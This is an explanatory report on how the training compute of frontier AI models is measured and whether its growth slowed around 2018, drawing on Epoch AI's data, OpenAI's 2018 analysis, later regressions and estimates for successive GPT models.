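# The slowing growth of compute used to train frontier AI models

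## What is training compute, and how is its growth measured?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in the training run that produces an AI model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip or cluster of chips performs per second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a public database of AI models, estimates that training AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 600,000 times as much.

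Training compute matters because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models between 2014 and 2024 to larger scale. From 2012 to about 2018, the training compute of the largest models grew roughly five- to tenfold a year, and most estimates for later years are between four- and fivefold. Epoch AI found a break in the trend around 2018 for the largest models of every kind, but it also found that the compute of the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. How much these two findings differ depends on which models one counts and how one estimates their compute.

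### Counting operations

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training it reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from those before it. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, so four more. Hence the rule of thumb, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out:

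training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) estimated GPT-3's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The model has 174.6 billion parameters (usually rounded to 175 billion) and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 1.746 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. They left out attention, the step in which the network relates tokens to one another, because it typically takes less than 10% of the total.

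Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula for training compute. *UberWeb* (2026) gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. For 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would make the estimate about thirty times too high. The total size of such a model therefore tells outsiders little about its training compute.

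Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, also needs a different formula for compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the operations used to generate the attempts, run them through a reference copy of the model, and update the parameters. The total is 10 operations per parameter for each generated token, or 8 without a reference copy.

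### Working back from the hardware

When a developer does not disclose parameters and tokens, the machines offer another route:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips fall short of that peak when they wait for data from memory or from each other. *Estimation*, the methods section of Epoch AI's documentation, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation is usually a guess.

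GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the standard example of the hardware method. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of leaked figures, puts the training run at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a figure the forum post *GPT-4 Predictions* also uses. With the midpoint of each range, training compute is 25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds a day, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some seventy times that of GPT-3.

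The inputs to this estimate are uncertain. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, gives the same duration and a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵, but only about 20,000 chips. Reaching that total with 20,000 chips requires a utilisation of about 42%; at 34%, the total would be 1.7 × 10²⁵. The difference is small on a scale where models differ by powers of ten. But the repost gives exactly the same total as SemiAnalysis, so the two accounts probably share an origin and do not confirm each other.

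Epoch AI counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although 8-bit operations are less precise and run faster. According to SemiAnalysis, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips (the generation after the A100) peaks at 99 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and at twice that in 8-bit. A company that moves its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can therefore record up to twice the compute on the same chips.

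### Growth rates and what they look like on a chart

Growth in training compute appears in the literature in three forms: as a factor per year, as a doubling time, or as orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If compute multiplies by *g* each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*, and the number of orders of magnitude per year is log₁₀ *g*. Three rates recur in the debate:

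| Growth rate | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5x a year | 3.4 months | 1.06 | 11 months | about 200,000x |
| 5x a year | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 17 months | about 3,100x |
| 4.2x a year | 5.8 months | 0.62 | 19 months | about 1,300x |

Doubling times make differences in growth look smaller than they are. After five years, training compute that doubles every 5.2 months will be about 2.3 times what it would be if it doubled every 5.8 months.

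Charts of training compute nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal factors. Steady growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. If the growth rate falls, the line still rises but becomes less steep, and if growth stops, the line is horizontal. Suppose the largest model of some year takes 1 unit of compute. At a steady 5x a year, the largest models of the next three years take 5, 25 and 125 units. If the rate instead falls from 5x to 4x and then to 3x, they take 5, 20 and 60. Even as the rate falls, the amount of compute added each year rises from 4 units to 15 and then 40. This second series therefore looks like accelerating growth on an ordinary axis and slowing growth on a logarithmic one, though both charts are correct.

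The simplest statistical model of a slowdown is a kinked exponential, which appears on the logarithmic chart as two straight lines that meet at the date when the slope changes. Real data may bend gradually or jump, so the date of the kink is often much less certain than its existence.

### One run, all research, and the stock of chips

The final training runs behind released models use a small part of an AI company's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026) calculate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that 9.6% of that went to final runs. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that were never released. Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclose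 their computing bills, and got 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The final runs' share of operations performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-prepared final run does.

Press reports can blur the distinction between a company's total research compute and the compute used to train one model. When The Information reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on "training its models" in 2025, Epoch AI interpreted the figure as the company's total spending on research compute. If Anthropic divides its spending as OpenAI did, an estimate of one model's training compute based on that figure would be about ten times too high.

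The compute stock is a still broader measure, covering all the capacity that a company, or the world, has running at a given time. Analysts often state it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same capacity. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta alone could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Stock and training compute can diverge for years, since a company may use new chips for experiments or for serving customers without making its largest training run any larger.

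The largest model is not always the best one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's stronger model of 2025, used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Training compute would therefore fall at that point on a chart of each company's newest flagship, but stay flat on a chart of the largest training run to date. Epoch AI also asks whether a model's total should include the compute that went into a larger model that wrote its training data. The usual convention leaves it out.

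### Which models count as the frontier

A frontier model is one of the largest by training compute at its release, but researchers set the cutoff differently. The narrowest definition includes only models that set a new record, so a single outlier can distort the trend, and no growth appears between records. In Epoch AI's list, GPT-3 held the record from May 2020 until August 2021, when AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo narrowly passed it with 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Three weeks later, Google's FLAN reached 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The record therefore stood still for more than fourteen months and then rose fivefold within a month.

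Epoch AI now counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Growth between 2010 and May 2024 was between about 5.2x and 5.4x a year for every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty. But Epoch AI's 2022 rule, which counted models a set distance above the average of a two-year window, would have given 3.7x a year on the same data. Lohn (2023) instead included models within 10% of the previous record. Two studies can therefore report different growth rates for frontier compute even if they agree on how much compute each model used.

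The models Epoch AI calls "notable" are a group further from the frontier. A model can qualify through citations, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or wide use. Many notable models are small, so the trend in their training compute describes the typical well-known system and is a poor guide to growth in the largest ones.

### How far to trust the numbers

Epoch AI's database now covers over 3,700 models, from 1950 to the present. Each record has a confidence grade that represents a 90% interval. The true value should be within a factor of 3 of the recorded one for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". A record can still be graded "confident" if only its utilisation is unknown, because the plausible range of utilisation is narrow. The grade reflects the least certain of the model's compute, parameter and data figures, so a record can have a low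 grade even when its compute figure is fairly certain.

At 5x a year, a factor of 3 is about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 is 17 months, and a factor of 31 is more than two years. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because the inputs come from second-hand reports.

OpenAI was open about the compute used to train GPT-3. In addition to the table in the original paper, it supplied the run's total operations and the measured speed of its chips for *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). In July 2023, Patel and Wong wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design closed because competitors could replicate it. Other companies have become similarly secretive. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It rated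 nine of its estimates as high-precision, and none of those were for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It gave no estimate for eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When neither the number of operations nor the hardware is known, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its performance. It fits a curve of test scores against compute for models whose compute is public, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would explain the model's scores. In trials on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is biased because a better training recipe can raise scores just as a larger training run does, so Epoch AI did not apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro. The method also doesn't work for reasoning models such as o1, because they use extra compute while answering, which raises their scores.

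Two methods of estimating training compute can give very different results for the same model. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation and in 16-bit arithmetic, those ranges imply a total between about 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Errors of this size distort a short trend much more than a long one. If compute really grew 5x a year between two models three years apart, an estimate three times too high for the later model would give an apparent rate of 7.2x a year, and one three times too low would give 3.5x. Over ten years, the same errors would give 5.6x or 4.5x. Adding more models to the fit helps when the errors are independent, but much less when the estimates for a whole group of secretive companies are all too high or all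 too low.

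## Did the growth of training compute slow around 2018?

The case for a slowdown begins with the steep trend reported in OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in May 2018. It estimates the training compute of 15 well-known systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that DeepMind presented in late 2017. A straight line through these estimates on a logarithmic chart had a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of 11.5x a year. The compute used in the largest training run grew more than 300,000-fold in a little over five years. It would have grown about sevenfold if it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips.

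Amodei and Hernandez aimed to estimate each system's training compute to within a factor of two or three, an error that hardly matters next to 300,000-fold growth. Their choice of systems matters more. They picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to make an estimate. With only 15 points, the last two strongly affect the slope.

Growth was fast even without those two. OpenAI estimated that AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train and that GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, took 79, which implies growth of 10.8x a year. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) But the GNMT figure is partly a guess. The production model had trained on far more data than the version whose hardware Amodei and Hernandez knew, so they multiplied their estimate by about 32. Neural Architecture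 Search, a Google project from November 2016, needed no such adjustment and came to at least 22 petaflop/s-days, which gives about 7.5x a year.

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon, noting that the hardware for the largest runs had cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But it expected cost to limit the number of chips eventually, and wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments would quickly become unaffordable if they kept growing at this rate.

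### The trend three years later

*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021), an April post on the forum LessWrong, added the largest experiments since 2018 to OpenAI's chart. It showed that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that a model on the old trend line would need roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

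The true shortfall was probably larger. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlexNet, it would have reached about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. That is 210 times GPT-3's compute, and by April 2021 the gap was well over a thousandfold. The first model in Epoch AI's list of notable models to pass 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025.

Readers of the post challenged its estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program from 2019. Lyzhov had estimated 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, but an earlier calculation on the same forum had given 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have left the trend roughly on track. The earlier calculation assumed that 600 agents had each trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs, Google's AI chips. Lyzhov replied that this was a misreading of DeepMind's announcement, because the agents had trained one after another. Lyzhov's estimate instead used 12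 agents, 44 days and 32 TPUs, values from DeepMind's later paper. Another commenter pointed out that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with the boards that hold them, and corrected the result to 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI now lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10²³. Both of these later figures are lower than Lyzhov's, which strengthens the post's conclusion, though that conclusion depended much more on the figure for AlphaGo Zero.

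### Regressions on a larger dataset

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to early 2022. They proposed that OpenAI had mixed two trends. They suggested that in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, companies began to train a separate class of very large models with roughly a hundred times the compute of other systems of the time.

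A system counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. Training compute for the other, regular-scale systems had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010, or grown 4.3x a year, with no change of pace around 2016. Compute for the large-scale systems grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months, or growing 2.3x a year.

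That rate is far below OpenAI's, but it is based on 16 models, and the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 7.7 to 17.1 months. Sevilla and colleagues warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. They had picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chosen a threshold to match. Lower thresholds included more models and gave somewhat slower growth, with doubling times of up to 11.6 months.

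They also divided the data at the publication of AlphaZero in December 2017, which gives a direct comparison with OpenAI's period:

| Models | Up to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All, from 2012 | 3.7 months (9.5x a year) | 4.5 months (6.3x a year) |
| Regular-scale, from 2012 | 4.5 months (6.3x a year) | 4.2 months (7.2x a year) |
| Large-scale, from September 2015 | 3.0 months (16x a year) | 8.7 months (2.6x a year) |

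For all models together, the change is small and the intervals overlap widely. Only the large-scale group slowed sharply, and its early rate of 16x comes from seven models in just over two years, several of them versions of AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues noted that the figures could also be read as a single trend that slowed a little after 2017. They preferred two trends, partly because they saw a break in funding. Outside estimates suggest that AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and that GPT-3, three years later, cost $4.6 million.

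Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, tested for a break more formally. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took the models in Epoch AI's database that had used at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder. (Epoch AI later described this rule as "within 10%" of the record, which would be much stricter.) Lohn then compared a straight line on the logarithmic chart with a kinked one. A kinked line always fits at least as well, because it has more freedom to bend towards the points, so the comparison needs a score that penalises extra parameters. One such score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

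BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here *k* is the number of parameters in the curve, *n* is the number of data points, and *L* is the likelihood, or how probable the data are if the curve is right. A lower score is better. With 100 data points, each extra parameter adds 4.6 to the score, so a kink lowers the score only if it improves the fit by more than 4.6 for each parameter it adds.

Lohn's kinked line scored 32 points better than the straight one, on a scale where a difference below 2 is insignificant and one between 5 and 10 is already strong evidence. A single steady growth rate since the early 2010s is therefore very unlikely. Lohn compared only these two shapes, though, so the result doesn't show that growth changed only once. It also doesn't independently confirm the 2022 result, because the data came from the database that Sevilla and colleagues had started.

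### Epoch AI's four curves

In 2024 Sevilla and Roldán repeated the analysis for Epoch AI, with 333 compute estimates for notable models where the 2022 paper had 98. They fitted four curves to the training compute of frontier models, here the ten largest at release, between 2010 and May 2024:

- a simple exponential, with one growth rate throughout
- a kinked exponential, where the growth rate changes at some date
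- a discontinuous exponential, where both the growth rate and the level can change, so that compute may jump or drop at the break
- a hyperbolic curve, where growth becomes ever faster.

For the two curves with a break, they chose the break date with the lowest BIC that left at least ten models on each side. They then used bootstrapping to see how much the results depended on particular models. They drew 1,000 random samples from the original list, in which some models could appear several times and others not at all, and fitted the curves again to each sample. The spread of the results gives an interval for each growth rate and break date.

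Sevilla and Roldán ran the analysis with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two versions of DeepMind's Go program. BIC scores are comparable only within a column, because the columns use different data.

| Curve | BIC without the two models | Latest growth rate | BIC with them | Latest growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 222.4 | 5.3x | 239.3 | 5.3x |
| Kinked | 201.5 | 4.2x from January 2018 | 201.4 | 3.3x from January 2018 |
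| Discontinuous | 203.2 | 4.8x from August 2018 | 195.1 | 4.4x from June 2018 |
| Hyperbolic | 261.6 | – | 276.1 | – |

A single trend fitted to frontier compute gives growth of 5.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. But both curves with a break scored much better than the single trend, including in every bootstrap sample. In its preferred summary, Epoch AI leaves out the two AlphaGo models and uses the kinked curve, which gives growth of 4.2x a year after 2018 (3.6x to 4.9x).

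With the AlphaGo models included, Epoch AI gives 3.3x a year (2.8x to 4.1x) as the best fit, but in its own scoring the discontinuous curve does six points better than the kinked one. The discontinuous curve's latest growth rate is 4.4x a year. Without the AlphaGo models, that rate is 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x), and the two curves score less than two points apart, which is too little to choose between them. The evidence for some kind of break is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate after it.

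The earlier rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI fitted a simple exponential to only the frontier models released before mid-2020 and got growth of 6.9x a year (5.9x to 8.0x). At that rate, training compute would have grown from GPT-3's level to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI puts Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵, about a sixth of that. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would have given 4 × 10²⁵, and 5x would have given 8 × 10²⁵. This comparison depends on just two models, but like the regressions, it suggests that the pace of the 2010s did not last.

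### The AlphaGo problem

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero learned by playing games against themselves, and most of their training compute went into simulating those games. Both used a very large amount of compute just before the suspected break in the trend, which makes growth look faster before the break and slower after it.

Sevilla and colleagues had already found in 2022 that the measured slowdown among record-setting models depended on whether they included the two AlphaGo models. Between 2009 and 2016, record training compute doubled every 7.2 months. Between 2016 and 2022, it doubled every 7.5 months without the AlphaGo models, which is practically no slowdown. With them, the later doubling time was a year according to the paper's text, or 8.5 months according to its table. In the 2024 analysis, there is still a break without the AlphaGo models, but adding a kink improves the BIC by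 only 21 points, compared with 38 when they are included.

Another difficulty is that the estimates for these models have changed enormously. OpenAI's 2018 figure for AlphaGo Zero, which iTnews reported in *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, was about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's later list of notable models, which runs to September 2025, gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 240 times less. By that estimate, AlphaGo Zero was not close to the record when it appeared. Epoch AI gives no reason for the change alongside the list. It may have stopped counting the simulated games, but that is a guess.

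The columns below show how much the growth of the record since 2013 depends on the figure for AlphaGo Zero. The first uses Epoch AI's list unchanged, and the second replaces only that figure with OpenAI's original one.

| Period | Growth of the record, current list | With OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 500x | 500x |
| 2015–2016 | 22x | 22x |
| 2017–2018 | 1.3x | 24x |
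| 2019–2020 | 36x | 2x |
| 2021–2022 | 9x | 9x |

Growth stays fast until 2018 and then almost stops if we use OpenAI's figure, as Lyzhov found. With the current figure, growth almost stops in 2017 and 2018 instead, and is fast again afterwards. This reverses Lyzhov's comparison, with the record growing about 22-fold from the start of 2015 to the start of 2018 and about 47-fold from then to April 2021.

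The result also depends on where the rows begin and end, since GPT-4 raised the record almost eightfold only ten weeks after the last row ends. The flat stretch in the first column begins with GNMT, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is close to the OpenAI estimate that includes the guessed factor of 32. Without GNMT, the record still grows only about fourfold in 2017 and 2018. Both columns contain a pause of about two years, but at different times.

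The 2024 regressions must have used the higher figures, because neither AlphaGo model would be an outlier at the lower ones. Leaving the two out removes most of the problem but may not remove all of it, because AlphaZero stayed in. Sevilla and colleagues listed AlphaZero as a record-setter in 2017, whereas the current list puts it at 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a sixtieth of GNMT's compute. If the 2024 fit still used the old estimate, AlphaZero also made the growth before 2018 look steeper.

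### How well the break holds up

Epoch AI also varied the number of models that count as the frontier. For every cut-off from the top five to the top twenty, the discontinuous curve beat the simple one in all bootstrap samples. The differences in BIC were at least 38 points, which is close to the difference with the AlphaGo models and about twice the difference without them, so these tests probably included those models. The tests show that the choice of cut-off matters little, but they don't resolve the AlphaGo problem.

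The date of the change is much less certain. For the kinked curve without the AlphaGo models, the interval runs from October 2016 to August 2019. (Epoch AI calls this an 80% interval in its text and a 90% interval in its table.) For the discontinuous curve, it runs from September 2014 to June 2020. The change could therefore have come a year or more before or after 2018.

Epoch AI also used cross-validation to test how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. This involves fitting the curve to nine tenths of the data, measuring the error on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until every tenth has been left out once. Without the AlphaGo models, the average squared error was 0.53 for the simple curve, 0.51 for the kinked one and 0.54 for the discontinuous one, so by this measure the break hardly improves the predictions. When Epoch AI analysed Google DeepMind's models separately,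 the curves with a break again had better BIC scores but did not predict better, and for them it kept the simple curve.

The evidence for a break is weaker than the 21-point difference in BIC scores suggests, because the scores are calculated as if every model were a separate piece of evidence, and many frontier models are closely related. For example, Google built U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva on PaLM, so all four appear in Epoch AI's list at 2.5 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Together they contain little more information about the trend than one of them would.

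Among all notable models, there is no clear break. Their training compute grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024 (3.7x to 4.6x), and a simple exponential had the best BIC score. The best kinked curve bends upwards, to about 5.6x a year after 2018. Growth at the frontier could still have slowed. Notable models scatter much more widely around their trend than frontier models do, with about six times the squared error, so a modest change in their growth rate would be hard to detect. The two groups could also easily have behaved differently. If the largest models pulled away from the rest in the 2010s and then grew at the same pace as everyone else, only the frontier would show a slowdown. Epoch AI's numbers are consistent with this, since frontier compute grew 4.2x a year after 2018 and notable models' compute grew 4.1x a year over the whole period.

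Growth slowed later for language models. Fitted as a single trend, the training compute of the ten largest grew about 10x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but a trend with a break around June 2020 fits better, with growth of 5.0x a year afterwards (3.1x to 7.3x). Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started well below the largest systems in other fields, grew quickly as companies moved resources to them, and slowed once they caught up with the overall frontier around the time of GPT-3.

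Part of that steep climb comes from the starting date. Epoch AI began the series in June 2017 because that is when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. This leaves out GNMT, which came nine months earlier. No language model in Epoch AI's list passed GNMT's training compute until Facebook's RoBERTa in July 2019. A series that began with GNMT would start much higher and climb less steeply, although the estimate of GNMT's compute is one of the least certain.

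The slowdown of language models in 2020 was separate from the break around 2018. Before 2020, the training compute of language models grew 10x a year while they were catching up with the largest models of any kind, whose growth had probably already slowed. That rate is therefore weak evidence of how fast the whole frontier could grow, and the fall from 10x to 5x should not count as a second slowdown of the frontier.

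### A reserve of idle computing

Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the break is that machine learning experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with the computing power that already existed. Once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of the available chips. Above roughly 10²² FLOP, companies also needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took more time and money.

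This fits OpenAI's 2018 account of the early period, in which most of the results on its chart from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large-scale results in the following two years used 10 to 100. A group could go from one chip to eight by buying a few more machines. The current list also fits, since the record was 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 2016 and did not pass 10²² until September 2019.

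Yet Epoch AI says it is not confident in this explanation and that the data cannot show what caused the slowdown. The older estimates for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017, also count against a barrier at 10²² FLOP, since they are more than ten times higher. Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other causes for the slower growth of large models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed. The chip shortage came too late to explain a break in 2018. Undisclosed models would only make growth look slower in the data than it was.

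### One step down or a continuing decline?

If a reserve of idle computing ran out, growth should step down once and then continue as fast as companies could build clusters. If each further increase became harder than the one before, the growth rate would instead keep falling. If the rate starts at 4.2x a year and falls by a tenth every year, training compute grows about 450-fold in five years, compared with 1,300-fold at a constant 4.2x.

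None of these analyses fitted a curve whose growth rate falls throughout. Lohn compared a straight line with a line that had one kink. Epoch AI's curves allowed at most one break, and its hyperbolic curve can only represent accelerating growth. If growth had declined gradually, a kinked line would still have fitted better than a straight one, because two straight segments follow a bend more closely than one. The BIC scores therefore support slower growth in the later years but don't show whether the change was sudden.

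In both versions of the table above, growth almost stops for two years and then picks up again. This looks more like a pause than a steady slowdown, which may be why the discontinuous curve fits as well as the kinked one. But each period has only a handful of record-setters, so a pause would be hard to tell from an ordinary gap between large projects.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the newest figure. It counts the five largest language models and finds that frontier training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, a total increase of about 10,000-fold. This is compatible with a slowdown around 2018, but the data start too late to show one on their own. The slowdown appears only when this rate is compared with that of the earlier frontier, which grew 6.9x a year up to mid-2020 by Epoch AI's estimate and faster still by OpenAI's.

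The 5x is also somewhat higher than the 4.2x that Epoch AI found for the frontier after 2018, but the two rates cover different models and years. The 4.2x includes 2018 and most of 2019, when the record hardly moved if AlphaGo Zero is excluded. A line that starts in 2020 omits that period, so it can be steeper even if both rates describe the same history. The difference is also small compared with the uncertainty of the fits, since the interval for the discontinuous curve runs from 3.8x to 6.0x.

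Steady growth of 5x a year since 2020 would be evidence against a continuing slowdown, but the average alone does not show that growth was steady. Total growth would have been almost the same if the rate had fallen evenly from 7x a year at the start of the period to 3.5x at the end.

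## What do the GPT generations show about the pace?

OpenAI's numbered GPT models, which date back to 2018, offer another way to check whether growth has been steady. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), training compute grew roughly 100-fold with each whole-number generation up to GPT-4. But the time between those generations also grew.

The ranges in brackets show how much an estimate changes under plausible assumptions. The row for GPT-6 Astra compares it with GPT-4.5 because there is no usable figure for GPT-5.

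| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of predecessor | Years between | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 7 × 10¹⁹ (rough) | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1 × 10²¹ (rough) | 14x | 0.7 | about 50x |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 310x | 1.3 | about 85x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (1.7 to 2.5 × 10²⁵) | 67x | 2.8 | 4.5x |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2 × 10²⁶ (6 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶) | 10x (3x to 19x) | 2.0 | 3.2x (1.8x to 4.5x) |
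| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably less than GPT-4.5 | below 1x | 0.4 | below 1x |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ (6 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷) | 7x GPT-4.5 (3x to 20x) | 1.5 since GPT-4.5 | 3.5x (2x to 7x) |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute rose 67-fold in 2.8 years, or 4.5x a year (67^(1/2.8) ≈ 4.5). From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, it rose about tenfold in just under two years, or 3.2x a year.

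GPT-3 is the last model in the series whose figure comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The figures for GPT-1 and GPT-2 need some guesswork. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and was trained on 100 passes through about a billion tokens of text, so the usual rule gives 6 × 1.17 × 10⁸ × 10¹¹, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI did not say how many tokens it used to train GPT-2. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million repeats of GPT-2's training run, and the table's figure follows from that comparison.

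*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by multiplying a reported 280 billion active parameters by 13 trillion tokens and by 6. This is close to the estimates based on hardware, but both methods rely on unofficial reports. tmychow also multiplies GPT-3's compute by 100, but that assumes the pattern of 100-fold growth, so it can't be evidence for it.

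The tenfold increase in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is also tmychow's figure, given without a derivation. It implies 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, near the middle of the range implied by Epoch AI's hardware assumptions. But Epoch AI also estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from test scores, which would mean growth of only 1.8x a year. At the top of the hardware range, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, growth would be 4.5x a year, the same as between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Growth probably slowed after GPT-4, but these estimates don't rule out that it continued at the same rate.

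### A hundredfold per generation

Training compute grew about 300,000-fold over the three generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4, an average of 67x per generation, but the steps varied widely. The first looks especially small, at 14x, but if the figures for GPT-1 and GPT-2 could each be off by a factor of three, the true multiple could be from about 2x to 130x.

The intervals between releases are much better known than the compute figures. GPT-2 came eight months after GPT-1, GPT-3 another 15 months later, and GPT-4 almost 34 months after that, so the wait roughly doubled each time. Even if each model had used exactly 100 times the compute of the one before, annual growth would have fallen from about 35x between GPT-2 and GPT-3 to 5.2x between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The slowdown therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful figure for GPT-2.

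In the publication Transformer, Epoch AI analyst Josh You made the same calculation for future models. A model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow 10x a year, which he called unrealistic. One every three years would require growth of about 5x a year, which he thought might be feasible. If training compute grows 5x a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the largest language models, a 100-fold increase takes 2.9 years. At 4x a year it takes 3.3 years, and at 3x it takes 4.2.

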